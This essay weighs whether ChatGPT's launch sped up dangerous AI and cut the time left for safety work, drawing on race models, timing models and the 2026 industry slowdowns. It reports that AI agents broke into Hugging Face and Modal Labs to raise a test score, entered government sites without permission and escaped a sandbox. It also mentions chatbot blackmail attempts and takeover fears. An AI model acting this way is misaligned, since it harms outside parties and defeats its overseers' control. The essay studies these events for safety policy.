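The philosopher Toby Ord gave an argument for a lasting rise in 2014. He wrote in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that an early hour spent building a movement could plausibly produce a hundred hours of work later, because recruits bring in other recruits. But the calculation already includes this compounding, and people who joined after a later chatbot would also have recruited others. The launch could have raised growth permanently only if its recruits were better at drawing people in or the field had more room to grow. Ord also expected such growth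 to flatten once a movement had reached the people who were easiest to interest.

McAleese's forecast from before the launch implied growth of about 17% a year up to 2025, while the later count implies 26%. If the launch caused the whole difference, and growth then fell back to 17%, the extra work would offset about twelve months of acceleration with ten years to go, or six and a half months with five years to go. The true figures must be well below these upper limits, because part of the difference comes from the later count using a longer list.

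Most of these figures count a researcher-year equally in 2023 and 2032. One row gives later work more weight by halving the value of work for every two years before dangerous AI arrives. In the table, this weighting makes an earlier arrival less harmful, because there will be a final two years before dangerous AI whenever it comes. An earlier date changes how many people are working during those two years, and a field that has grown faster for longer will have more of them.

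This holds only if the final stretch is as long as it would have been without ChatGPT. If racing leads companies to go from nearly dangerous systems to dangerous ones in six months instead of two years, the lost time is the most valuable kind, and it would be hard to make up for with more staff.

### Research that has to be done in order

The formula also assumes that two researchers working for one year can replace one researcher working for two years. Nate Soares of MIRI disputed this in *A note about differential technological development* (2022), a few months before ChatGPT came out. He was answering researchers who say their work is good on balance because it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities.

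Soares offered a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, then bringing it two years closer is "a death sentence", even if the 900 parallel person-years get done in exchange.

Soares gave general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as examples of such sequential work, which took individuals years of thought. A field may also need a new generation to grow up with slightly wrong ideas before someone can see past them. Observing how current models behave is parallel work, since many people can do it at once. Most of the safety papers that followed ChatGPT are closer to this kind, so on Soares's view they cannot replace the lost weeks.

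The toy model gives a yes-or-no answer, which makes it hard to apply to a pull-forward of a month or two. With ten years to go in 2022, a new 25-year project would have finished too late even without the pull-forward. The lost weeks matter only if the longest necessary piece of research would have finished just before the original date. If, for illustration, its remaining length is equally likely to be anything from zero to 50 years, each month of pull-forward lowers the chance of finishing in time by one in 600, or about 0.17 percentage points. To offset that loss, the extra parallel work would have to raise the chance of success by at least as much for each month.

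One commenter asked Soares for numbers of this sort, arguing that an action often affects timelines much less than it affects other things, such as the attitudes of the people building AI. The commenter cared most about the time between understanding roughly what AGI will look like and reaching strong superintelligence, and guessed that doubling it would be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. Another commenter thought this period would probably be negative, because people would build a superintelligence before they understood it.

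Others doubted that alignment is mostly sequential. One noted that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, while engineering speeds up greatly when a country assigns many people to it, as in wartime. The reply was that engineers can work in parallel once somebody has found a framework, and that alignment did not yet have one. Four years later, much of the disagreement among safety researchers is about whether it still lacks one.

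Another comment suggests that the launch could even have shortened one sequential step in safety research, the wait for better models, by speeding up capabilities. For example, the features that a small image-recognition network learns from handwritten digits are hard to interpret, but those of a larger network trained on photographs mostly make sense. Christiano likewise found that research on debate had to wait for better models.

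Ord counted sequential work as a reason to start early, but was less sure of it than of any other factor. The examples Ord knew from business involved a couple of years at most. If alignment is similar, losing a month or two from a decade would do very little harm. But extra calendar time has benefits besides research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that if AI research is not fully automated until 2045, the present safety community will have 20 more years to understand the transition and build resources.

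### When AI systems do some of the research

As of 2026, AI systems do a growing share of research, so headcount is a poor measure of effort. A researcher with a team of AI agents may do several times as much work as they could in 2022, while one working on a problem that agents handle badly may do no more than before.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* argues that cumulative progress matters more than when research passes a particular speed. It also gathers forecasts of the speed-up. In one survey, domain experts gave a 20% chance that AI research and development would be three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that automated researchers could speed up algorithmic progress tenfold in December 2031.

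If AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, the effect on the allowance is modest. Tripling everyone's output in the final year raises it from 10.2 to 12.0 months in the ten-year example. The effect would be different if AI sped up capabilities research alone, which is quite possible because improvements in a model's coding are much easier to check automatically than improvements in its honesty.

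Computing power then becomes the better unit, since AI researchers need chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) measures all effort in computing power, which each laboratory divides among customers, capabilities research and safety research. When the share for one kind of research is fixed, that research adds up by the same formula as researcher-years, with computing power raised to an exponent in place of people.

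How much the launch set back safety research depends on the unit used to measure it. The launch probably brought dangerous AI closer mainly by causing chips to be bought earlier. If so, laboratories would reach the dangerous point with about as much computing power as they would have had later, and a safety team with a fixed share of the chips would lose little. The main losses would be in things that do not grow with the number of chips, such as sequential thinking, legislation and the training of senior researchers.

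Gan's model covers only the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it outperforms human experts in every field. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months, and laboratories spend 50% of their computing power on capabilities research and 5% on safety. Half of the safety learning at that 5% share happens without any dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so raising the share from 5% to 25% makes safety learning only about 1.6 times as fast.

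In the model, that fivefold increase in safety's share lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. A common rule that slowed every laboratory, stretching the takeoff to 69 months, lowers it to 4.1%. Extra time reduces the risk far more than extra effort does, largely because what researchers learn in one month reduces the danger in every later month. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from an AI Futures Project scenario and does not present them as estimates. The result applies to ChatGPT only if its launch made the takeoff shorter or more competitive. Starting the same 18-month takeoff a few weeks earlier would do much less harm.

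### What models of racing assume

The best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

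If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 67% with three. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and 33% for three. The risk is higher if every team can see every capability. At full enmity, it is then 67% for two teams and 75% for three, because a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead.

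On this model, the launch looks bad in every respect. It drew Google fully into a race that OpenAI had been leading, probably made the companies more hostile to one another, and showed all of them what a rival could do. But the model leaves out time and the accumulation of safety knowledge. A team can be as safe as it likes if it accepts a lower score, so additional safety researchers have nothing to discover. The model can therefore describe racing, but not the awakening to AI risk that followed the launch.

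Later models differ on whether fear of a catastrophe slows companies down, which matters because the awakening was supposed to make them more afraid. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear doesn't slow them. A catastrophe harms all players equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a company compares moving first with moving second. Companies rush even when they expect to lose money by rushing. Safety research still helps in that model, because the gap between what companies do and what would be best for society narrows as the research nears completion.

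The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). They model two firms that can change speed at any moment while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that neither firm would gain by abandoning. If the risk is high, the firms hold back. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, and which one they settle into depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

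The models differ because restraint has different effects in each. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a leader that pauses lowers its own chance of disaster, since the danger depends on how far the leader's capabilities are ahead of safety. In the other model, a company that holds back leaves the danger to whoever moves next and gives up the prize. OpenAI's hurry in November 2022 fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a false rumour about a rival could be enough to make patient companies race.

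The two models also treat information differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, and knowing about a close rival leads it to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching and responding to each other, and hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. A public launch is therefore harmful in the first model and mildly useful in the second. However, the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises at the same rate however many people work on safety, so the model can represent a boom in safety research only by assuming a faster rate. A faster rate favours restraint, but even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race.

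In a race between countries, the gap between winning and losing matters most. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives each of two countries a choice between a moratorium, which is perfectly safe, and racing, which has a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing country wins. Losing without a catastrophe lowers a country's payoff by W, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two equal countries have both paused, and one could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70% by breaking the agreement. In the model, it would gain from doing so only if W were above about 0.53. Self-interest can therefore support a moratorium if losing is not too much worse than winning.

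There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. A rival's unsafe choice in one round strongly predicted a participant's unsafe choice in the next. Participants made fewer unsafe choices when the private risk was highest, but the estimated effect was small compared with its margin of error. The participants' behaviour resembles Google's after November 2022 more than a calm calculation of risk, though the stakes in a laboratory game are much smaller.

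Models of when to build advanced AI leave out competition and focus on the rate of safety progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder in which delay is worthwhile as long as safety is improving proportionally faster than other dangers are accumulating. In that model, any speeding up of AI development is a loss while safety research is progressing quickly and the other dangers are small.

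Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reaches a conclusion more favourable to speed, partly because it counts only the interests of people alive now, who will die of ordinary causes if they wait too long. Bostrom also assumes that safety research moves at a moderate pace until AGI-ready systems exist, then very quickly for some weeks or months because researchers can work on the systems themselves. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. On these assumptions, a launch that brought AGI closer could be harmless or even helpful, but only if the companies then pause. Bostrom leaves that to decision-makers, and the launch may have made pausing harder by giving each company more rivals that might not pause.

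## Arguments over speed and safety, and where informed observers stand

Like Bostrom, people who defended OpenAI's pace in 2023 counted on a later slowdown. They argued that developers could move quickly while models were weak and slow down when it mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down for a while in 2026, which was the first real test of that argument.

### The charge of burning timeline

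A person can object to ChatGPT's launch while believing it hurt nobody. Critics argue that harmless chatbots "burn timeline" because each success attracts money and research, so AI becomes dangerous sooner and alignment researchers have less time to learn how to control it. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compares OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a threat, and carries on as usual until then. The comparison can look unfair if only direct harm counts, because every barrel of oil adds to warming whereas GPT-3 did no damage.

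How much this matters depends on how much harm each month of acceleration does. Before GPT-4 came out, Christiano guessed in a forum discussion that speeding up AI by a year would lower humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point. At that rate, speeding it up by one month would lower the chance by less than about 0.08 points, and two months by less than about 0.17. The illustration based on Soares's sequential research gave about 0.17 points a month, roughly twice Christiano's upper limit. Both figures are guesses, but even a tenth of a point is equivalent to about eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, so a small effect on timelines could still do serious harm.

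Alexander had not asked anyone at OpenAI for their reasoning, but reconstructed three arguments its staff might rely on. All three involve losing time now in exchange for more time later, when researchers could use it better.

### Keeping a lead to spend later

Suppose careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones. They can slow down for two years without falling behind, but only once. If they do it now, alignment researchers get two extra years to study how to stop language models from using offensive language. If they wait until just before dangerous systems appear, researchers get those two years with models that could invent weapons. The careful developers should therefore go at full speed now and save their lead until then.

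The argument fails if the lead disappears before anyone can use it. Alexander points out that OpenAI caught up with DeepMind, and that several competitors had comparable systems within months of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E. Alexander thinks the research "moved everyone forward together and burned timelines for no reason". Cottier's case studies mostly support this, since DeepMind had a better model seven months after GPT-3.

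Three and a half more years of racing have not produced a long lead either. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei writing in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. ChatGPT gave OpenAI far more users than anyone else, but the argument depends on a technical lead. The launch also spurred Google, the competitor best equipped to catch up, to compete harder, so it may well have shortened OpenAI's technical lead.

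The idea is still some argument against an early pause. One forum member was about 90% in favour of a six-month pause in 2023, mostly as a way to wake people up, but later became less sure. A badly timed pause could let the followers close the gap, leaving the leaders less room to slow down when it mattered.

### Using up the easy progress

Alexander next argues that doing a lot of AI research early would lengthen the period between AI that is somewhat smarter than people and AI that is vastly smarter. Researchers would want that period to be long, because they could study the weaker systems and perhaps get their help. If people have already found the easy improvements in algorithms, further progress requires bigger computers, which take a long time to build and are hard to hide. If nobody has looked for those improvements, a moderately superhuman AI could find them itself and become much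 more powerful before anyone noticed.

Nobody knows whether a shortage of computing power would hold back an AI that was improving itself. Alexander's later Astral Codex Ten post, *My AI Opinions*, calls this one of the biggest gaps in his understanding. Self-improvement could fizzle out, or it could "go vertical". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If so, almost four years of intense research after ChatGPT had not used up the easy progress.

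The argument is also a better defence of publishing research than of launching a chatbot. ChatGPT contained few new ideas, and it sped up AI mainly by attracting money, much of which was spent on chips. More chips would give a self-improving system more computing power. OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve users in 2025, and a company in a hurry could switch such chips to research.

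A commenter on OpenAI's record described the disagreement using two deliberately oversimplified worlds. In one, AGI arrives when computing becomes cheap enough. OpenAI's early models then do only good, because people get a warning and researchers get something to study while the date stays the same. In the other, AGI arrives after people have made a certain number of discoveries, so making any of them sooner brings the date closer. The commenter thought the real world was nearer to the second and judged OpenAI mostly harmful. Neither world accounts for total spending on AI, which is what ChatGPT's launch changed most. Even if computing is the bottleneck, AGI comes sooner when companies buy more of it.

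The same commenter guessed that OpenAI had shortened AI timelines by three to seven years. That figure covers the company's whole history, including its bet on GPT-3 and its investment in RLHF, and most of that speedup would have happened even if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private.

### Early scares

Alexander's last argument is that AI will at some point do something frightening enough to make governments and companies act, and that it would be better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before. Going faster now might lengthen that interval, for the reasons given in his other two arguments. Bing's chatbot tried to blackmail people in February 2023, but nobody was harmed and everyone laughed it off.

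In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of the cloud company Modal Labs to get a higher score on a test of their hacking ability, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for a coordinated slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people had become far more alarmed as they learned the details.

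This supports Alexander's guess that a scare can change what companies do, but not the hope that the scare would come early. Amodei worried that a similar swarm of agents, no better aligned but more capable, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, which is much closer to five months than to five years.

ChatGPT probably did little to change the interval between the scare and the greater dangers. The agents could break into other companies only once they were good enough at hacking, so if the launch brought those abilities forward by a month or two, it brought the scare and the dangers forward by about the same amount. The launch may still have helped, because by 2026 officials and journalists already knew what an AI laboratory was and could respond within weeks.

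### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI published its own defence in February 2023, writing that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one" because people and institutions could experience each system, adapt to it and write rules while the stakes were low. OpenAI also wanted to learn from deploying weaker systems, so that it would not have only one chance to get a powerful one right.

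Developers had been able to use ChatGPT's underlying model for about ten months before its release, so the launch advanced AI's abilities only slightly but showed them to many more people. OpenAI then learned a great deal from users who found ways around its safeguards.

Alexander objects that OpenAI was not following its own argument. A company that wanted society to adjust would release a system, then wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next one. OpenAI instead launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft with Bing's chatbot in February and released GPT-4 in March. It did avoid doing years of research in secret and then releasing everything at once, but Alexander notes that there are many better plans between that and full speed. West at the AI Now Institute disagrees with Alexander about which dangers matter most, but also worries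 that companies are releasing products before anyone understands their behaviour and misuses.

Soares, whom Altman had invited to comment on a draft, did not think that releasing weak systems would smooth out the sharp changes he expected, or help with a system that people have to get right the first time. He thought researchers could learn from existing models by studying how they worked inside, without releasing stronger ones, and that even if capabilities research halted, there would be many years of alignment work to catch up on.

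How much public releases help safety depends a lot on whether the lessons carry over from one generation of models to the next. OpenAI has learned much from its release policy about misuse, which is similar from model to model. A swarm of agents that attacks outside companies to improve its score is a new kind of problem, and ten months of public testing on a chatbot would not have revealed it.

### Christiano on overhang and late safety work

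Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* defends a research method, not ChatGPT's launch, but two of its points apply to both. The first is that an overhang builds up if safety researchers avoid making AI useful. People underestimate AI for longer, so progress is slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they realise their mistake.

Low spending can create an overhang too. Christiano would much rather see the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. A company that built one for $1 billion could probably raise ten times as much almost at once and train something far stronger. After a $10 billion run, the same tenfold increase would cost $100 billion, which few companies could raise quickly. By this reasoning, the boom that followed ChatGPT left less room for a sudden jump later.

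Christiano's other point is that most effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems close to posing a real risk. Only then can they study models that cheat to get a high score, or that behave well only because they are in training. The Hugging Face incident is the sort of example Christiano had in mind. He thought these effects together "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down by avoiding RLHF, so on his account acceleration still does some harm.

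Christiano had gone further in the earlier forum discussion. He thought the hardware overhang was real, and that reducing it was worth more than all the extra work the safety community would have done if AI had moved more slowly five years before. But he thought acceleration did more harm in other ways, including by giving that community less time to grow. He also thought OpenAI should not be releasing improved systems if it cared mainly about the long-term future.

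Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, and that studying their alignment was like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. He thinks that in 2026 another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's view that a pause would have achieved nothing goes too far. In 2023, researchers learned how to search automatically for text that defeats a model's safeguards, and the alignment researchers whom Alexander consulted that year said they had plenty of work to do on existing systems. One of them thought the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on, but no longer did. Amodei also had a company to build in 2023, so it suits him to think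 a pause would have been pointless.

His two accounts are also hard to reconcile. In February 2026 he counted the few months gained by withholding Claude as a benefit to the world. But if time in 2022 and 2023 was nearly worthless to safety researchers, those months can have done little good except by delaying the race.

### Whether a slower rollout would have left people calm

Some defenders of OpenAI think the fast pace of events was useful. In a 2023 discussion, one commenter thought Google and others were about six months from releasing their own chatbots. The commenter argued that if ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 had not come out in such quick succession, the public might have got used to each small improvement and never become alarmed. The commenter had changed position several times over the previous month. They were reassured to see the world discussing AI risk, but still thought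 OpenAI had probably accelerated timelines overall.

The commenter also passed on an objection from a private chat. If OpenAI had held back and AI had advanced more slowly, some later product would have frightened the public, perhaps with just as much time left before AGI, and the race would have been weaker in the meantime. On this view, the launch is to blame for the race and deserves little credit for alarming the public.

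The frog argument is a good reply to this only if the alternative would have been smoother, and it probably wouldn't have been. The most likely alternative, at roughly 55%, is an assistant released alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. People would have gone from hardly knowing about language models to using GPT-4 in a single step. A staged release, or a slow expansion of Google's app for making lists and talking about dogs, would have been smoother. The argument works best for those cases, but they are less likely.

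The frog argument, that OpenAI gave society a useful shock, also conflicts with the company's defence that it wanted to spare society a sudden change. Both could be true if the shock came early and everything after it was gradual, but GPT-4 followed too soon for that.

A related argument is that safety researchers could start making real progress only once large language models existed. Much of the earlier theory treated AI as something like a conventional program, and a commenter in the same discussion thought most of that work would have been a dead end. If so, getting language models a year earlier can matter more than getting AGI a few months earlier. This argument may help defend GPT-3, but it helps less with ChatGPT because safety researchers were already working on the models behind it.

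### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times, each time after something went wrong. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause model training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

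That last pause came after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without permission, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar". During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In November the company said that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order.

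According to Amodei, no incident at Anthropic prompted the company to act. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training on a vast body of text, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and would extend the delay if progress was disappointing, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment projects, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

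In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
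| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before research use, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| The same 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
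| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, take their figures from the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so the figures are not an independent check. They explain that a waiting period gains little time because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They conclude that these proposals would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

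ChatGPT's launch probably brought dangerous AI forward by 30 to 60 days, while by these rough estimates the pretraining delay pushed it back by two or three. For that delay alone to offset the launch, a day gained in late 2026 would have to be worth 10 to 30 days lost earlier. Someone who agrees with Amodei about bacteria might accept that ratio. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and cannot have delayed the field by much more than that. A mandatory 60-day wait would fully offset the launch, but Anthropic has so far adopted only the 14-day version, as an experiment.

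Some people outside the companies doubt that the slowdowns set them back much. One commenter on the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that somebody would expose a fake pause after such a public statement. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped new sign-ups to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A training pause may therefore have been less of a sacrifice than it looked.

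Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. He said this in early September, before the longer pause and the new rules on internet access.

As one way to make pacing verifiable, Amodei proposed in September that each frontier company give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with such evaluators.

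Evaluators could catch a problem that would not show in a company's own conduct. Models that are safe only because their abilities are limited lose that safety as they improve, so the need to slow down can grow even if the company's conduct stays the same.

The promise has partly held up. Both companies slowed down and admitted that their safeguards were inadequate. But OpenAI acted only after its agents had got out, and the slowdowns gained much less time than even Amodei thinks is necessary.

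### Where observers stand

Few people have given a clear verdict on ChatGPT's launch. More often they have judged OpenAI or the AI race, so readers have to infer their view of the launch.

| Observer | Verdict, or the nearest thing to one | Premise behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | Net harm, from OpenAI's work in general | Technical leads do not last, so speed now buys no safety later |
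| Oliver Habryka | Net harm | The launch drew Google and Microsoft into the race |
| Helen Toner | Harm to companies' conduct | Urgency led rivals to weaken their reviews |
| Paul Christiano | Possibly harmful, but small | The public would soon have noticed language models anyway |
| Dario Amodei | Little lost by not pausing in 2023 | Weak models teach researchers very little |
| Sam Altman and OpenAI | Net benefit | People adapt best to one system at a time |
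| Sarah Myers West | The wrong thing to argue about | Existing harms and concentrated power matter more than AGI |

Christiano and Habryka disagree about how much the ChatGPT launch shortened AI timelines because they disagree about how technology develops. Christiano told Habryka that he gives more weight to fundamentals, such as cheaper computing and growing knowledge, while Habryka sees events as more contingent and random. Christiano called it reasonable to regard the launch as "a really destructive decision", and objected only to how large an effect Habryka thought it had.

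Karen Hao takes the contingent view much further in a 2025 book on OpenAI, arguing that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not put unlimited money into scaling until after ChatGPT. Google's leaders had rejected Jeff Dean's proposal to pool computing for one giant model, and Meta's were not interested in large language models. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a technology without explaining exactly what it was for. If Hao is right, the next chatbot might have taken years to arrive. But in October 2022, GPT-4 already existed and Microsoft was already pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers, so Hao makes a better case for the importance of OpenAI than of this one launch.

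The case for net benefit has fewer named supporters. A 2023 forum post argued that OpenAI had reduced the risk of extinction, mainly by releasing products that were helpful but visibly fallible, which gave the public something concrete to discuss. The forum member who lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 25% gave most of the credit to GPT-4's effect on governments. If ChatGPT deserves even a twentieth of the credit for that five-point drop, it reduced the risk by 0.25 points. That is about how much risk would rise from bringing timelines forward by a month and a half, at the higher of the two rates for lost time. However, ChatGPT should get credit only for what would not have happened without it, and the launch may have led governments to act just a month or two sooner.

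Observers' judgments also depend on how they think AI can be made safe. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Anyone who believes this might regret a lost month less than someone optimistic about technical solutions would, because a month is a small part of the time they need and no agreement is possible until politicians take AI seriously. Lifland has not drawn that conclusion about ChatGPT. MIRI's move from research to advocacy in 2024 is consistent with this reasoning, though Soares's work there also gives the best argument that lost time cannot be recovered.

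People who want a full stop tend to judge the AI race as a whole. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the driver must stop, not merely slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a criticism of Anthropic that applies equally to OpenAI in 2022. Amodei wants to lead the field so that others copy Anthropic's safety practices, and admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that competitors copy both the practices and the speed, which is a bad trade-off if the practices are inadequate.

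West rejects the terms of the debate. She wants regulators to enforce existing laws against AI companies and to look harder at how few firms control the money and computing that AI needs. Her remedies could also affect when AGI arrives. Stricter enforcement would probably slow companies down, but breaking up their market power could put more teams in the race, which raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

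Other sceptics doubt the companies' motives. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the call did not seem genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). His doubt looks less justified after the November delay, though a delay that amounted to two or three days does not refute it.

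### Changes of mind

The clearest changes in position came from the heads of AI companies. Altman argued in 2023 for learning through steady releases, but in the summer of 2026 he said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. By September he was discussing a voluntary pause with staff and hoped rival laboratories would join. Amodei, who thought a pause pointless in 2023, now wants legal limits on speed. He still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build it first.

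Neither man has said that the 2022 launch was a mistake. Amodei attributes his change of position to what models can do now, so he can still defend his old one. Altman's new position is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's 2023 statement that it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of releasing systems, including an accelerating race, came to outweigh the benefits. OpenAI's Charter also committed it to stop competing and start helping if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, typically with a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Alexander asked in 2023 who would decide whether a rival had reached that point and was careful enough. When the companies slowed down in 2026, each paused its own work but kept competing.
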